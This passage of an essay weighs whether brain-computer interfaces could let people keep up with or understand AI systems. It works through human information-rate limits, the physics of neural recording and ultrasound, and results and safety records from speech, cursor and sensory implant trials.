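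An optic nerve could carry the speech decoder's 14 million weights, at 16 bits each, in a little over two seconds. A person taking them in at 45 bits a second, the top of the range for reading, would need 58 days without sleep. Zheng and Meister also calculated that a person who absorbed 10 bits a second, day and night, for a hundred years would acquire less than 4 gigabytes, which is about the size of a language model with two billion weights. Many models are far larger. So nobody could come to understand a model that size or larger by taking in its weights one at a time, however good the connection was.

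### Whether behaviour undercounts thought

Many people feel that they think far more than they manage to say, a feeling Zheng and Meister call the "Musk illusion". They argue that a person could do any one of about a thousand things in the next second, and so feels able to do all of them at once. They predict that Musk's brain would communicate through a Neuralink device at about 10 bits a second, a rate that a telephone could also handle.

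They support this with research on vision, where the feeling of richness is misleading. A scene seems sharp and colourful everywhere, but people see much less detail a few degrees from the centre of gaze, and dinner guests who close their eyes can describe little of the table. They also point out that chess grandmasters consider possible moves one at a time, although considering many at once would be a large advantage.

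A harder objection is that the brain may absorb a great deal unconsciously. Zheng and Meister respond with an experiment in which growing up surrounded by vertical stripes changed the wiring of kittens' visual cortex. The kittens saw edges within a 40-degree range of orientations instead of the full 180, and learning this takes log₂(180/40), or about 2 bits. A lasting change in the brain can therefore require very little information. The calculation doesn't cover everything an animal learns without awareness, and Zheng and Meister accept that some unconscious route might exist, though they know of no convincing proposal for one.

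Angle, in *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, also accepts a bottleneck and estimates it at under 50 bits a second. He works for Paradromics, which makes high-bandwidth implants, so he has a commercial reason to prefer a higher number.

Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds*, points out a gap in the evidence: every measurement comes from people using their ordinary bodies on a fixed task, so a faster stream of plans or meanings could exist inside the brain without being detected. Blindfolded solvers and card memorisers partly fill this gap because they take in information without moving much, but they still have to store it and report it later. Whether a hidden stream exists remains an empirical question, which an implant could help answer if its user learned to communicate faster than people can talk.

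Jiang doubts that the stream is orders of magnitude faster than behaviour, partly for an evolutionary reason. Mammals' brains differ in volume by a factor of several thousand, but their main rhythms have stayed at similar frequencies. One explanation is that muscles work at similar speeds in all mammals and the brain has to keep time with them. This is suggestive at best, since a rhythm's frequency is a poor guide to how much information the activity carries.

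His argument about consent is stronger. A device that recorded more of the brain would pick up words the person was reading silently, words they were suppressing and several candidates for what to say next. None of these counts as something the person has said until they select and confirm it, and confirming takes attention. Designers could skip confirmation and let the program act on its best guess, but then nobody could be sure that the message was the person's.

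Jiang also explains how a slow stream of information can be enough for a rich life. Someone turning a cube makes only a few decisions a second, while their trained hands control grip, force and timing. Conversation works similarly, because a few words can call up a great deal that both speakers already know. For example, a doctor who says "it's benign" conveys a lot of meaning in very few bits.

A faster link between brain and computer would save little time in understanding an opaque AI model. If the model uses concepts that people already have, a short explanation could be enough, and an ordinary screen could show it. If the model uses unfamiliar concepts, people first have to learn them, which is likely to take much longer than receiving the explanation.

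Jiang thinks a device could not spare people the work of learning a physical skill by writing it straight into the brain. A pianist's pattern of brain activity would suit that pianist's hands, muscles and years of correcting mistakes, so another person would still have to make their own adjustments. He leaves open whether a device could write facts and abstract concepts, which would matter most for cooperating with AI and understanding it.

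### What limits a device that reads single neurons

*Physical principles for scalable neural recording* (Marblestone et al., 2013) gives first approximations of what it would take to record all of the roughly 75 million neurons in a mouse brain a thousand times a second.

The first limit is the mixing of signals. A spike that is 100 times stronger than the noise beside the electrode fades to the level of the noise about 28 × ln 100 ≈ 130 micrometres away. In mouse cortex, a sphere of that radius contains about 800 neurons, and the electrode records the sum of all their voltages. Spike sorting has to separate them again. Claude Shannon's formula for the capacity of a noisy channel shows how hard this is:

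C = B log₂(1 + S/N)

Here C is the capacity in bits a second, B the range of frequencies in hertz, and S/N the signal power divided by the noise power. For the outer 400 neurons, with B at 10,000 hertz and S/N at about 16, the capacity is roughly 40,000 bits a second. Reporting whether each of the 400 fired in every millisecond takes 400,000 bits a second. Neurons are silent most of the time, so compression could reduce this to about 20,000, which would barely fit within the capacity.

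Marblestone and colleagues put the limit at about 100 neurons per electrode, and thought that 5 to 10 might be possible with the software of the time. Implants in animals averaged between one and two. At 100 neurons per electrode, recording every neuron would take 750,000 electrodes in a mouse brain and 800 million in a human brain, which has about 80 billion neurons.

The next limit is damage, because every electrode inside the brain takes up space. *Capturing the Electrical Activity of all Cortical Neurons* (Kaszás, Meszéna and colleagues, 2025) measures this damage with the "butcher number", the number of neurons a device destroys when inserted, divided by the number it records. One clinical array in the paper's comparison has 96 needles, each about 80 micrometres square and 1.5 millimetres long. Together the needles fill 0.92 cubic millimetres, a volume of human cortex that holds about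 23,000 neurons. The array recorded 80 neurons, so its butcher number is 288.

For the patient this is a small loss, about one neuron in 3.5 million. It becomes serious when engineers try to record most of the neurons in a region. If a device kills *b* neurons for each one it records (its butcher number), it can record at most 1/(1 + *b*) of the neurons in that region. With *b* at 288, that is about a third of one percent. The finest silicon probes that surgeons have used in people have butcher numbers of 6 to 9, which would let them record at most 10 to 14 percent. The best devices in animals reach about 1.5 to 2, which raises the limit to 33 to 40 percent. Kaszás and colleagues want a number below 0.05. Their figures are rough because they come from geometry rather than counts of dead cells, and they leave out neurons that die later from inflammation.

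Making electrodes thinner would reduce the damage, but thin electrodes buckle. Suppose each electrode can pick out three neurons and sits on its own shaft. To record every neuron while displacing less than 1 percent of the tissue, the shafts could be at most 0.6 micrometres thick. The thinnest shaft that can enter the cortex unaided is about 5 micrometres thick. Stiffness depends on the fourth power of thickness, so a 0.6-micrometre shaft would be nearly 5,000 times less stiff. Some groups instead attach soft threads to a stiff wire, push both in and pull the wire out, but the wire causes damage. One such device recorded 1,355 neurons in mice, with a loss of about 3,200. Even if 90 percent of the neurons in that tissue were almost silent, it recorded only 5 to 10 percent of the active ones.

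Kleinfeld, Luan and colleagues (2019) were more optimistic in *Can One Concurrently Record Electrical Spikes from Every Neuron*. Their back-of-the-envelope calculations of strength, heat, noise and the space between cells suggested that rigid electrodes made of existing but unusual materials could record nearly every neuron in the cortex. One way is to put many electrodes on each shaft. With 50 per shaft, the 1 percent rule allows a thickness of 4.6 micrometres, close to the buckling limit.

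The disagreement is mostly about whether the brain would tolerate thousands of such shafts close together. Kaszás and colleagues think it very unlikely, because as few as 16 carbon fibres, each 7 micrometres thick, caused a measurable scarring reaction. Most other studies compare a few thin shafts with thicker ones, so they don't show whether the brain would tolerate thousands.

### Heat and wireless transmission

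Electronics in the brain also produce heat. Marblestone and colleagues assumed that brain tissue can tolerate a rise of about 2 °C for some hours. A half-gram mouse brain would reach that limit at about 40 milliwatts, or half a billionth of a watt for each of its 75 million neurons. They estimated that electronics would have to become 100 to 1,000 times more efficient to record the whole brain within this limit. Guidelines for long-term implants allow 40 milliwatts per square centimetre of surface, and a 96-channel system had already come close to that level.

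Sending the data out by radio makes the problem worse. By Shannon's formula, the signal power needed to send C bits per second over a bandwidth of B hertz is (2^(C/B) − 1) times the noise power. When C equals B, the signal must be as strong as the noise. Sending data ten times as fast over the same bandwidth takes a signal 1,023 times as strong. A set of tiny implants can't avoid this by splitting up the data, because their radio signals would interfere with one another.

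Infrared light and ultrasound have much shorter wavelengths than the radio signals in question, so a receiver can tell transmitters apart by their position, and many transmitters can share the same frequencies. Safety limits also allow ultrasound up to 72 times the power density they allow for radio.

### Channel counts and the case for hundreds of millions

Today's devices have far fewer channels than these calculations consider. Synchron's device, which sits in a blood vessel, has 16, Neuralink's has about 1,000 and Paradromics' about 1,600. A team at Mount Sinai (2024) set a record in early 2024 by using more than 4,000 electrodes in patients, on arrays that Precision Neuroscience makes for the surface of the brain. The largest counts come from laboratory experiments. *A very large-scale microelectrode array for cellular-resolution electrophysiology* reports recording spikes on 34,187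 electrodes at once, from a piece of mouse retina lying on a chip.

Some advocates of enhancement think it would take a few hundred million connections to expand a person's working memory or to pass on thoughts without putting them into words. They want a machine to exchange signals with the brain as the brain's own parts do with one another. The corpus callosum, which joins the two halves of the brain, has about 200 million fibres, so a few hundred million connections is a natural target. That is about 300,000 times as many as Neuralink uses.

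A device with 300 million channels, each sending 1 bit per millisecond, would produce 300 billion bits a second. That is about 150,000 times what a low-energy Bluetooth link can carry, so the device would probably need an optical cable through the skull. If it had 10 square centimetres of surface, the heat guideline would allow 400 milliwatts in total, or about 1.3 billionths of a watt per channel.

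No experiment has established that this figure is right. Someone who only wanted to send instructions to an AI faster would need far fewer channels, because people choose what to say at tens of bits a second at most. More electrodes would still help, since a decoder makes fewer errors when it draws on more neurons, but the gain would shrink as accuracy approached 100 percent. Having more connections also does not necessarily make communication faster. The corpus callosum joins the brain's two hemispheres with 200 million fibres, yet people still type at 10 bits a second. Those fibres seem to make the hemispheres one mind instead of two, which is closer to what advocates of merging with AI want.

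tsvibt (2022), in *Prosthetic connectivity*, suggests linking areas of one person's brain that have few or no connections between them. Adding tens of thousands of connections where there were almost none might change how the person thinks, and they would be much easier to build than hundreds of millions. The idea is speculative and wouldn't connect the person to an AI, but it might help people understand AI if better thinking is what they lack.

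The number of connections can also overstate how much information an implant can send. Max Hodak, who runs the implant company Science Corp., told TIME that a chip with 100,000 electrodes might form a billion synapses once cells on it had grown into the brain. But if 100,000 electrodes drive all the synapses, the chip can send at most 100,000 independent signals, however widely the cells branch. Kaszás and colleagues think such combinations of living cells and electronics are promising but haven't yet overcome the main obstacles to scaling up.

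### Ultrasound and molecules

Merge Labs, which OpenAI has backed, plans to use molecules to connect with neurons and ultrasound to carry information in and out. It hopes to avoid putting electrodes in brain tissue.

The detail an ultrasound image can show depends on the wavelength, which is the speed of sound in tissue (about 1,500 metres a second) divided by the frequency. At 15 megahertz the wavelength is 100 micrometres, and a cube of human cortex that size contains about 25 neurons. Seeing single cells would require about 100 megahertz.

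Tissue absorbs high frequencies much more strongly than low ones. A common rule of thumb is half a decibel per centimetre for each megahertz. By that rule, only a hundred-thousandth of a 100-megahertz signal's power remains after one centimetre, and the echo weakens by the same factor on the way back. Marblestone and colleagues concluded that absorption might rule out single-cell ultrasound. At 15 megahertz, which gives about 100-micrometre detail, about 3 percent of the power survives the round trip to a depth of one centimetre, but only about a thirty-millionth survives the round trip to five centimetres. An instrument with that level of detail could therefore image the cortex near the sensor but not the whole brain.

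If ultrasound could reach the whole brain, it would cover about 1.2 billion cubes, each 0.1 millimetres wide, which is why it can seem to offer hundreds of millions of channels. Each channel would average the activity of dozens of neurons, so its signal would be much blurrier than one from an electrode inside the cortex. Sound is fast enough, crossing ten centimetres and returning in about 130 microseconds, but ultrasound usually detects blood flow, which lags behind the neurons by seconds.

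The molecules could in principle fix this. If a molecule attached to a neuron changed shape whenever the neuron fired, and ultrasound could detect the change, imaging would no longer depend on blood. The molecule's response time would then set the speed. Molecules could not carry the signal out of the brain themselves, because random diffusion is too slow over long distances. A molecule that diffuses at 100 square micrometres a second, roughly the rate of a small protein in water, takes about a sixth of a second to travel 10 micrometres, 17 seconds for 100 micrometres, and two days for a centimetre. Diffusion in brain tissue would be slower still.

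Super-resolution methods and genetic engineering are already improving ultrasound's detail, according to *Distillation of Neurotech and Alignment Workshop January 2023*, a summary of a meeting of 16 researchers. Using the molecules would probably require a way to deliver them, or the genes for them, to neurons across a large part of the brain.

Sending information into the brain is harder than reading it out. Ultrasound aimed through the skull usually has a frequency of around half a megahertz, because bone absorbs higher frequencies. At that frequency, its wavelength is about 3 millimetres. A cube of cortex 3 millimetres on each side contains nearly 700,000 neurons, so the beam would affect all of them together. That might change a person's mood or alertness, but it couldn't convey an explanation.

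Other methods also sacrifice speed for detail. *Multiregion neuronal activity* describes an optical method that might record up to a million neurons at once, but only about twice a second, while a spike lasts a millisecond or two. Engineers have also proposed molecules that would record a neuron's activity as a sequence of DNA or RNA. Marblestone and colleagues thought this physically possible, but someone would have to recover and read the sequence afterwards, which rules out a live exchange.

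### Keeping up with an AI's output

The gap in communication speed between people and machines depends on which data is counted. Musk compared a person's 100 bits a second with the trillions that computers exchange, but most of that computer traffic isn't meant for people. For understanding AI systems, a better measure is how much text an AI produces for people to read.

A token is the unit of text that a language model produces, equal to about three-quarters of a word. If an AI writes 100 tokens a second, it writes 4,500 words a minute. A person who reads 250 words a minute is 18 times slower. At 5 bits per word, the AI's text carries about 375 bits a second, far less than trillions.

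Now suppose that 30,000 copies of the AI write at once, without pause, and the same person has to read everything. The gap becomes 18 × 30,000 = 540,000. If a BCI let the person absorb text ten times faster, the gap would still be 54,000, and even that is optimistic, because it assumes that comprehension speeds up as much as delivery.

A person could also supervise an AI by reading a random sample of its output. In an eight-hour day at 250 words a minute, they would get through 120 passages of 1,000 words each. If 1 percent of all passages contained something wrong, the chance of reading at least one of them would be 1 − 0.99¹²⁰, or about 70 percent. Reading ten times faster would raise it to nearly 100 percent. If only one passage in 10,000 were bad, the same increase in speed would raise the chance from about 1 percent to 11 percent. Faster reading would therefore make sampling more effective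 even if the AI still produced far more text than the person could read. But the calculation assumes that the reader recognises a problem on seeing it. With an opaque model, a passage can look fine while the computation behind it is not, and reading more passages would not reveal that kind of problem.

The gap also grows with time. According to Marblestone and colleagues, the number of neurons that researchers could record at once with wired electrodes had doubled every seven years since the 1950s. Progress may have been faster since 2013, when they gave a figure of about 250 neurons for electrode arrays. In 2022 a team reported 1,355, which would imply a doubling about every 3.7 years. This estimate is rough because it compares two record results, both from animals.

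AI systems have improved much faster by one widely used measure, the length of tasks they can complete with a 50 percent success rate. Length here means the time a skilled person would need. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, found in *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) that this length had doubled every 89 days since 2024. A later correction reduced METR's values for recent models by up to 20 percent, and the organisation considers measurements beyond 16 hours unreliable. The UK AI Security Institute calculated in May 2026 that the length doubles every 4.2 months at an 80 percent success rate.

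If both trends held, AI task length would double 20 times, a millionfold increase, in the seven years that the number of recorded neurons took to double once. The two quantities aren't strictly comparable, because a model that does longer tasks doesn't necessarily write more text per minute, and recording twice as many neurons doesn't make a person communicate twice as fast. A link with hundreds of millions of connections might take many decades at these rates, since going from 1,355 recorded neurons to 300 million requires almost 18 doublings, or about 125 years at the older pace and 65 at the newer one.

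A new method such as Merge Labs' could break the trend, and AI could speed up the research, as OpenAI expects. But hardware has improved more slowly than software, and implants have to pass safety trials. Participants in the 2023 workshop ranked possible uses of brain technology for alignment, and judged that the ones likely to help most were also the least feasible and the slowest to develop. This is weak evidence, because they had two hours and were ranking their own impressions, but it agrees with the calculations.

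## What clinical trials of brain implants have achieved

To help a healthy person instruct an AI, an implant would have to beat an expert typist's 10 bits a second, and no published trial has yet done that with words. The fastest speech implants turn attempted speech into text at 60 to 80 words a minute, or 5 to 7 bits a second if each word carries 5 bits. That is still a large gain for someone who can no longer talk. The man with ALS in Card and colleagues' trial had communicated at 6.8 words a minute through carers who could understand him, and at 6.3 with a head-controlled mouse.

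### From attempted speech to text

The woman with ALS in Willett and colleagues' 2023 trial reached 62 words a minute by attempting to speak. The previous record for any BCI was 18, set by a system that decoded attempted handwriting. But with a 125,000-word vocabulary, the decoder got nearly one word in four wrong. Limiting the vocabulary to 50 words cut the error rate to 9.1%, though 50 words are only enough for simple requests. On each test day she had to attempt 260 to 480 prompted sentences so that the researchers could retrain the decoder. Recording and training took an average of 140 minutes a day.

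In the same year another team reached 78 words a minute with a woman who had severe paralysis, using 253 electrodes on the surface of her brain. The median word error rate was 25%, according to *From deep brain stimulation to brain–computer interfaces*. Limiting the vocabulary to 1,024 words probably didn't make the task much easier, because when Willett and colleagues reran their own data with larger and larger vocabularies, errors stopped rising at around 1,000 words.

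Accuracy improved greatly in the trial that Card and colleagues described in 2024. After 30 minutes of training data, the man's system decoded a 50-word vocabulary with 99.6% accuracy. On the second day, after another 1.4 hours of data, it decoded a 125,000-word vocabulary with 90.2% accuracy. Accuracy reached 97.5% by the fifteenth session and was still at that level more than eight months after the operation, at about 32 words a minute. Card and colleagues estimated that smartphone dictation gets about 5% of words wrong, and that able speakers get 1 to 2% wrong when they read a paragraph aloud.

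The man had 256 electrodes in the speech areas, and the woman had 128. Willett and colleagues had found that each doubling of electrodes cut the word error rate by about 43%. By that rule, doubling hers would have lowered her error rate from 23.8% to about 13.6%, so the extra electrodes alone can't explain his rate of 2.5%. He also spoke at half her speed, and the trials differed in software, electrode placement and patient. With one person in each trial, nobody can tell how much each difference mattered.

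At first a researcher had to be present whenever he used the system. From day 281 after surgery, his carers could set it up themselves, which took about 20 minutes. His use then rose from an average of 3.7 hours a day to 9.5, and he used it on 364 of the next 397 days. He also kept a full-time job. By the end of the period covered by Card and colleagues' 2026 report, he had used the system for more than 3,800 hours and communicated nearly two million words, at an average of 56 words a minute.

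Of his 183,060 sentences, 53.3% were exactly right when they appeared. He corrected another 12.9% and rated 26.1% "mostly correct", a label he used when roughly two-thirds or more of the words were right. Together these make up the 92% he rated as at least mostly correct, a figure that makes the system sound more accurate than it was.

The participant's utterances averaged 10.7 words. If errors fell at random, getting 53.3% of such utterances exactly right would require about 94% accuracy per word. The true accuracy may be lower, because errors tend to cluster. In tests with prompted sentences, accuracy exceeded 99%, but only when he spoke aloud, at about 31 words a minute. At home he came to prefer mouthing words silently, which was faster and less tiring, and in tests this method was 96.5% accurate. Fatigue, the topic and sentence length also affected accuracy.

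The table gives results for prompted sentences, where the researchers knew what the person was trying to say.

| Trial | Person | Electrodes | Words a minute | Words wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Willett and colleagues, 2023 | Woman with ALS | 128 in the cortex | 62 | 23.8% |
| Surface-electrode trial, 2023 | Woman with severe paralysis | 253 on the surface | 78 | 25% |
| Card and colleagues, 2024 | Man with ALS | 256 in the cortex | 32 | 2.5% |
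| Card and colleagues, 2026, aloud | The same man | 256 in the cortex | 31 | Under 1% |
| Card and colleagues, 2026, mouthed | The same man | 256 in the cortex | 50 | 3.5% |

Three of the five rows describe one man, so the low error rates have only one person behind them.

### How much the language model supplies

Picking one word out of 125,000 equally likely words takes log₂ 125,000 ≈ 17 bits. Ordinary English is far more predictable, so a word carries only about 5 bits. When a decoder produces the right word, the brain signals may therefore have supplied as few as 5 bits, and the language model the other 12 from the statistics of English. At the man's 56 words a minute, the brain signals may have supplied fewer than 5 bits a second rather than 16.

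The woman's results show how much the language model helped. Before it was applied, the network got 19.7% of her phonemes wrong. If those errors fell at random, about 58% of four-phoneme words would contain a mistake (1 − 0.803⁴ ≈ 0.58). After the language model was applied, 23.8% of words were wrong. With the 50-word vocabulary, the network got slightly more phonemes wrong (21.4%), but only 9.1% of words were wrong because the program had far fewer words to choose from.

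Willett and colleagues concluded that good performance did not rely too heavily on the language model, because the raw phonemes often made sensible sequences. That is a fair point, since a language model with no usable signal could only produce plausible sentences unrelated to what she was trying to say. But she could not have communicated with the raw phonemes alone, and a better language model later improved the results without any new brain data.

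A language model helps more with ordinary sentences than with surprising ones, but surprising words carry the most information. Card and colleagues found that accuracy was higher for words that had appeared more often in the training data, and their participant had to spell out some proper nouns letter by letter. A researcher using an implant to give an AI precise instructions about an unfamiliar subject would probably have this problem far more often than someone asking for the air conditioning to be turned on.

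### Producing a voice as the person speaks

The text also lags behind attempted speech. Words appeared on the man's screen about a fifth of a second after he attempted them, but finishing a sentence took a median of 1.8 seconds, and more than 5 seconds for sentences of 20 words or longer. These delays make it hard to interrupt, or to answer before the conversation has moved on.

In 2025 two teams tackled the delay by producing sound directly. Ellery, writing for the University of California, describes a method from its Berkeley and San Francisco campuses that turns brain signals into audible speech in near-real time. The participant, a paralysed woman named Ann, had 253 electrodes on the surface of her brain. An earlier system waited until she had finished a sentence, but the new one decodes continuously. Popular Science's *Brain implant helps woman with paralysis speak with her own voice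 again* reports that she hears her own voice within about a second.

The other team, at the University of California, Davis, worked with the same man as Card and colleagues. *An instantaneous voice-synthesis neuroprosthesis* (2025) describes a system that let him change his intonation and sing short melodies. Its delay was 25 milliseconds, about as long as people take to hear their own voices, according to UC Davis' *First-of-its-kind technology helps man with ALS 'speak' in real time*. *Full‐Stack Architectures for Intelligent Brain‐Computer Interfaces* gives a delay of less than 10 milliseconds, probably because it counts only the computing time.

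The system's speed made it less accurate. Listeners understood almost 60% of the synthesised words, compared with 4% of his unaided speech. The text system gets more than 96% of words right using the same electrodes. The voice system turns brain activity into sound moment by moment, without a language model to choose the words, so it can't use the end of a sentence to correct the beginning. Working this way also lets it produce interjections and words it wasn't trained on. The two scores come from different tests, but the gap suggests that much of the text system's accuracy comes from its language model and from waiting for more of the sentence.

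Progress here has been quick. In 2024, *Online speech synthesis using a chronically implanted brain–computer interface* reported a system for another man with ALS that could synthesise only six keywords, which listeners recognised 80% of the time. In *Encoding of speech modes and loudness in ventral precentral gyrus*, Srinivasan, Wairagkar and colleagues (2026) decoded with 94% accuracy how loudly the Davis participant meant to speak, while getting only 3% of words wrong. A person talking to an AI might use loudness and intonation to mark emphasis or doubt that text would lose, though they add very few bits of information.

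### Cursors, typing and the companies' trials

The Davis participant's cursor rate of 2.90 bits a second equals about 23 correct picks a minute on his 196-square grid, where each pick counted for about 7.6 bits. His electrodes are in the speech area, and Card and colleagues consider the result comparable to what others have achieved with electrodes in the hand area.

Neuralink reports much higher rates. The French site Tesla Mag (2026), which compiles the company's announcements, gives these figures from its January 2026 update, when it had 21 participants:

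- Several participants reached 8 to 10 bits a second with a cursor, which Neuralink says is the average for able-bodied people using a mouse. One exceeded 10 in his first week.
- Some typed at up to 40 words a minute by linking ten letters to ten imagined fingers.
- Signals improved in 18 of the 20 participants who followed the first, in whom some of the implant's threads had pulled back.

The company reported all of these figures itself, and the best scores come from an unstated share of its participants. Grid scores also depend on the grid, because each selection counts for more bits when the squares are smaller and more numerous. At 5 bits per word, 40 words a minute is only 3.3 bits a second, a third of the best cursor score. Both figures can be correct, because grid targets are random whereas English letters are predictable, so each selection conveys less when a person is typing. The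 lower figure is the relevant one for instructing an AI in words.

Neuralink's most useful asset may be its data. Participants have recorded more than 50,000 hours of brain activity, according to The News International's *Neuralink brain implant trials reach 50,000 hours*, and the company now uses these recordings to train decoders in advance. In one experiment, a model trained on one participant beat a second participant's existing decoder after the company adjusted 1% of the model's weights for the second person. If this holds for more people, new users would need far less calibration. It would also mean that people's brain signals for movement have a good deal in common.

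By November 2026 Neuralink counted more than 30 participants, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had allowed it to start a pivotal trial, the kind that companies rely on when they ask to sell a device. The trial, called LINK, will test whether people with ALS can control digital devices in ways that make them more independent, and whether the implant is safe and reliable over the long term, according to Engadget's *Neuralink receives FDA approval for 'pivotal' brain implant trial in ALS patients* (2026). Neuralink has not said how many people will take part. The FDA's permission covers only the trial, and no regulator had approved any Neuralink device for sale by late October, according to Tesla Mag.

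Neuralink also has a speech trial, VOICE, which aims for 140 words a minute. The company has described participants speaking to their families in a reconstructed voice, but Tesla Mag's summary gives no speeds or error rates for them.

Paradromics (2026) reported in September that the first person to receive its Connexus implant, a woman in her sixties with a motor neuron disease, had answered open-ended questions and talked to her grandchildren by phone. The implant transmits its recordings wirelessly through intact skin, whereas the Davis participant has connectors fixed to his skull. The company quoted two of her remarks that the system decoded perfectly, but gave no overall error rate.

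Its chief executive, Matt Angle, called the device "the world's most sophisticated conduit between human intention and AI" and said users would soon be able to query and control AI models more effectively. Even if he is right, the device sends information only from the person to the AI.

Synchron and Precision Neuroscience have developed less invasive implants with correspondingly simpler uses. In 2024 Synchron reported no device-related deaths or permanent disabilities among six people in the year after they received its implant, which sits in a blood vessel. Its 16 electrodes are enough for clicks and menu choices. Precision's thin surface array received FDA clearance in 2025, but only for use of up to 30 days. That suits surgeons mapping the brain during treatment rather than patients who need a permanent way to communicate.

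### Writing touch and sight into the brain

Trials of stimulation have also helped people, in narrower ways. Flesher and colleagues reported in Science in 2021 that a paralysed man steering a robot arm picked up and moved objects in about half the time when he could feel the arm's contacts, with the median falling from 20.9 seconds to 10.2. He could see the objects throughout, so the artificial touch gave him something that sight did not.

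The amount of information was small, however. In an earlier study of the same man, the researchers found that he typically began to feel a pulse train at about 35 microamperes and could tell two currents apart when they differed by about 15 microamperes. They used no more than 100 microamperes, which leaves about five distinguishable strengths on each electrode, or a little over 2 bits. The practical number is probably lower, because recognising one strength by itself is harder than comparing two. Changing the electrode moves the sensation to another part of the hand, which adds some information, but neighbouring electrodes often produce sensations in overlapping places.

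Stimulating the visual cortex has let blind people perceive simple shapes. In 2021 Fernández and colleagues described a 57-year-old woman, blind for 16 years, who had a 96-electrode array in her visual cortex for six months. She could identify some letters when several electrodes were stimulated together. Surgeons removed the array without complications. In 2020 Beauchamp and colleagues used electrodes on the surface of the visual cortex, stimulating points in sequence as if tracing a letter on someone's palm. Blind participants recognised up to 86 shapes a minute. If each shape could have been any of 26 letters and the participants made no mistakes, that rate would be 4.7 bits × 86/60, or 6.7 bits a second. This upper bound is well below the 28 to 45 bits a second that people achieve by reading.

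Neuralink plans a visual implant called Blindsight. The FDA gave it a "breakthrough" designation in September 2024, which speeds up the agency's review but doesn't authorise anything. Tesla Mag found that the company had not since published a date for a human trial.

Writing information into the brain is harder than reading it out, partly because it is harder to collect data on what stimulation does. To train a speech decoder, researchers show someone a sentence and record their brain activity as they try to say it. Researchers can repeat this thousands of times a week, and they know which sentence the person is trying to say. To learn what a stimulation pattern does, they have to deliver it and ask what the person felt, one pattern at a time, and the person may not have good words for it.

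Errors are also harder to fix when stimulating the brain than when decoding speech from it. A language model can correct a wrongly decoded phoneme based on which words are likely. But if a pulse activates the wrong neurons, no software can correct the error before it affects the person's experience, so the brain has to learn to interpret the signal or ignore it. Stimulation also produces voltages that drown out the tiny signals of nearby neurons, so a device that both stimulates and records needs ways to remove that interference. Strong stimulation can set off a seizure, which limits how much current researchers are willing to use.

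Medical need has also pushed developers toward implants that only read brain activity. People who can't speak can usually still see and hear, so a speech implant of this kind gives them most of what they are missing.

The best evidence that sending signals into the nervous system can convey language comes from cochlear implants, which stimulate the auditory nerve instead of the cortex. With at most 22 electrodes, they let many deaf people follow speech. The signal is crude, but it reaches a brain that can already turn sound into words, or that learned to in childhood. Even so, users receive words only at the speed of ordinary speech. No comparable implant exists for ideas, because nobody knows which pattern of activity in which neurons corresponds to a concept, let alone to one the person has never had.

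The most successful trials aren't relevant to understanding an AI, because they sent information out of the brain and an explanation has to go in. To help someone understand an opaque model better than a screen would, an implant would have to write information into the brain that the eyes and ears can't deliver as well, and no trial has tried this.

### Safety and signal loss over the years

The longest safety record comes from BrainGate, the research programme behind both the Willett and the Card trials. An interim report published in Neurology in 2023 covered 14 adults who had received arrays since 2004 and had lived with them for a combined 12,203 days, about 33 years. They had 68 adverse events related to the device, or about two per year of implant use. Six of these were serious, or about one every five and a half years of use. The most common problem was irritated skin around the connector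 on the skull. Nobody had an infection inside the skull, was permanently disabled by the device, or needed it removed for safety reasons.

Fully implanted devices should avoid the skin problem, since nothing passes through the scalp. Neuralink said in a company update that it has recorded no serious adverse events related to its device, but independent researchers haven't checked this claim.

These trials are so small that the absence of a complication doesn't show that its risk is low. If none of *n* people has a given complication, the true risk could still be as high as 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) with 95% confidence. This upper limit is 19% for infections inside the skull among BrainGate's 14 participants, and 13% for the 21 people Neuralink had at the time of its claim. The real risks are probably much lower, but these trials alone can't show that.

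Stimulation has a shorter track record, but the results are encouraging. Researchers in Pittsburgh and Chicago reported in 2025 that stimulation to produce touch sensations had caused no serious harm in five people over a combined 24 years. One had received it for ten years, and more than half of his electrodes still produced sensations.

Signals from implanted electrodes fade more slowly than many researchers feared. BrainGate's team analysed 20 electrode arrays in its first 14 participants and found that, on average, 35.6% of the electrodes picked up spikes. This share fell by only 7% over participants' time in the trial, which averaged 2.8 years and reached 7.6. Of the 14 arrays the team tested for decoding movement, 11 gave a useful signal throughout. The larger problem was that arrays differed widely from the start, for reasons the team could not identify.

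The Davis participant has done better than average. More than 90% of the electrodes on each of his arrays detected at least two spikes a second for over 19 months. The two studies used different tests, though, so their percentages aren't directly comparable. To check whether the electrodes kept responding to speech in the same way, Card and colleagues measured how much the activity on each one rose when he spoke. They compared the patterns from different days using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two patterns match in proportion and 0 when they have nothing in common. For three of the four arrays, the similarity stayed above 0.6 even across gaps of more than 18 months, while the fourth hardly responded to speech.

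A pattern with a similarity of 0.6 to its earlier form has still drifted, which is why decoders need updating. Luo, Angrick and colleagues (2023) reported in *Stable Decoding from a Speech BCI Enables Control* that a man with ALS used their decoder for three months without recalibration. Card and colleagues' system retrains itself in the background, using sentences the participant has marked as correct. This works well, but it depends on him to confirm what he meant. A decoder for something less definite than words, such as a half-formed plan, would have no confirmed answers to learn from.

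### What these trials can show about healthy users

One person has communicated nearly two million words with a speech implant, which is enough to prove that such an implant can work at home for years. No control group is needed, because a placebo effect can't make a computer write down the sentence someone was silently mouthing. But a single case can't show how often the result would be repeated. The speech trials described here include at least five people, and their published results range from excellent to barely usable.

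The benefit to a healthy person is also much smaller, because it depends on what the implant replaces. The man with ALS now communicates about nine times faster than he did with his head mouse. For an able-bodied user, the implant's 56 words a minute compares with 51 for typing on a keyboard, 36 on a smartphone and about 160 in conversation. *Toward the Clinical Translation of Implantable Brain–Computer Interfaces for Motor Impairment* uses the last two figures for comparison. Someone who can talk would communicate more slowly with the implant. They might gain privacy and free hands, but those gains fall far short of letting them keep pace with an AI.

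Healthy users might do better than paralysed ones, because their brains and muscles still work together and they could provide perfect training data by talking. But today's speech decoders read commands meant for the mouth, which naturally limits them to the speed of speech, about 13 bits a second. On 30 October 2026 Musk predicted that Neuralink's device would exceed the fastest human speech and typing within a few years. To do that in words, it would have to read a faster brain signal that comes before speech, and none of these trials has shown that such a signal exists.

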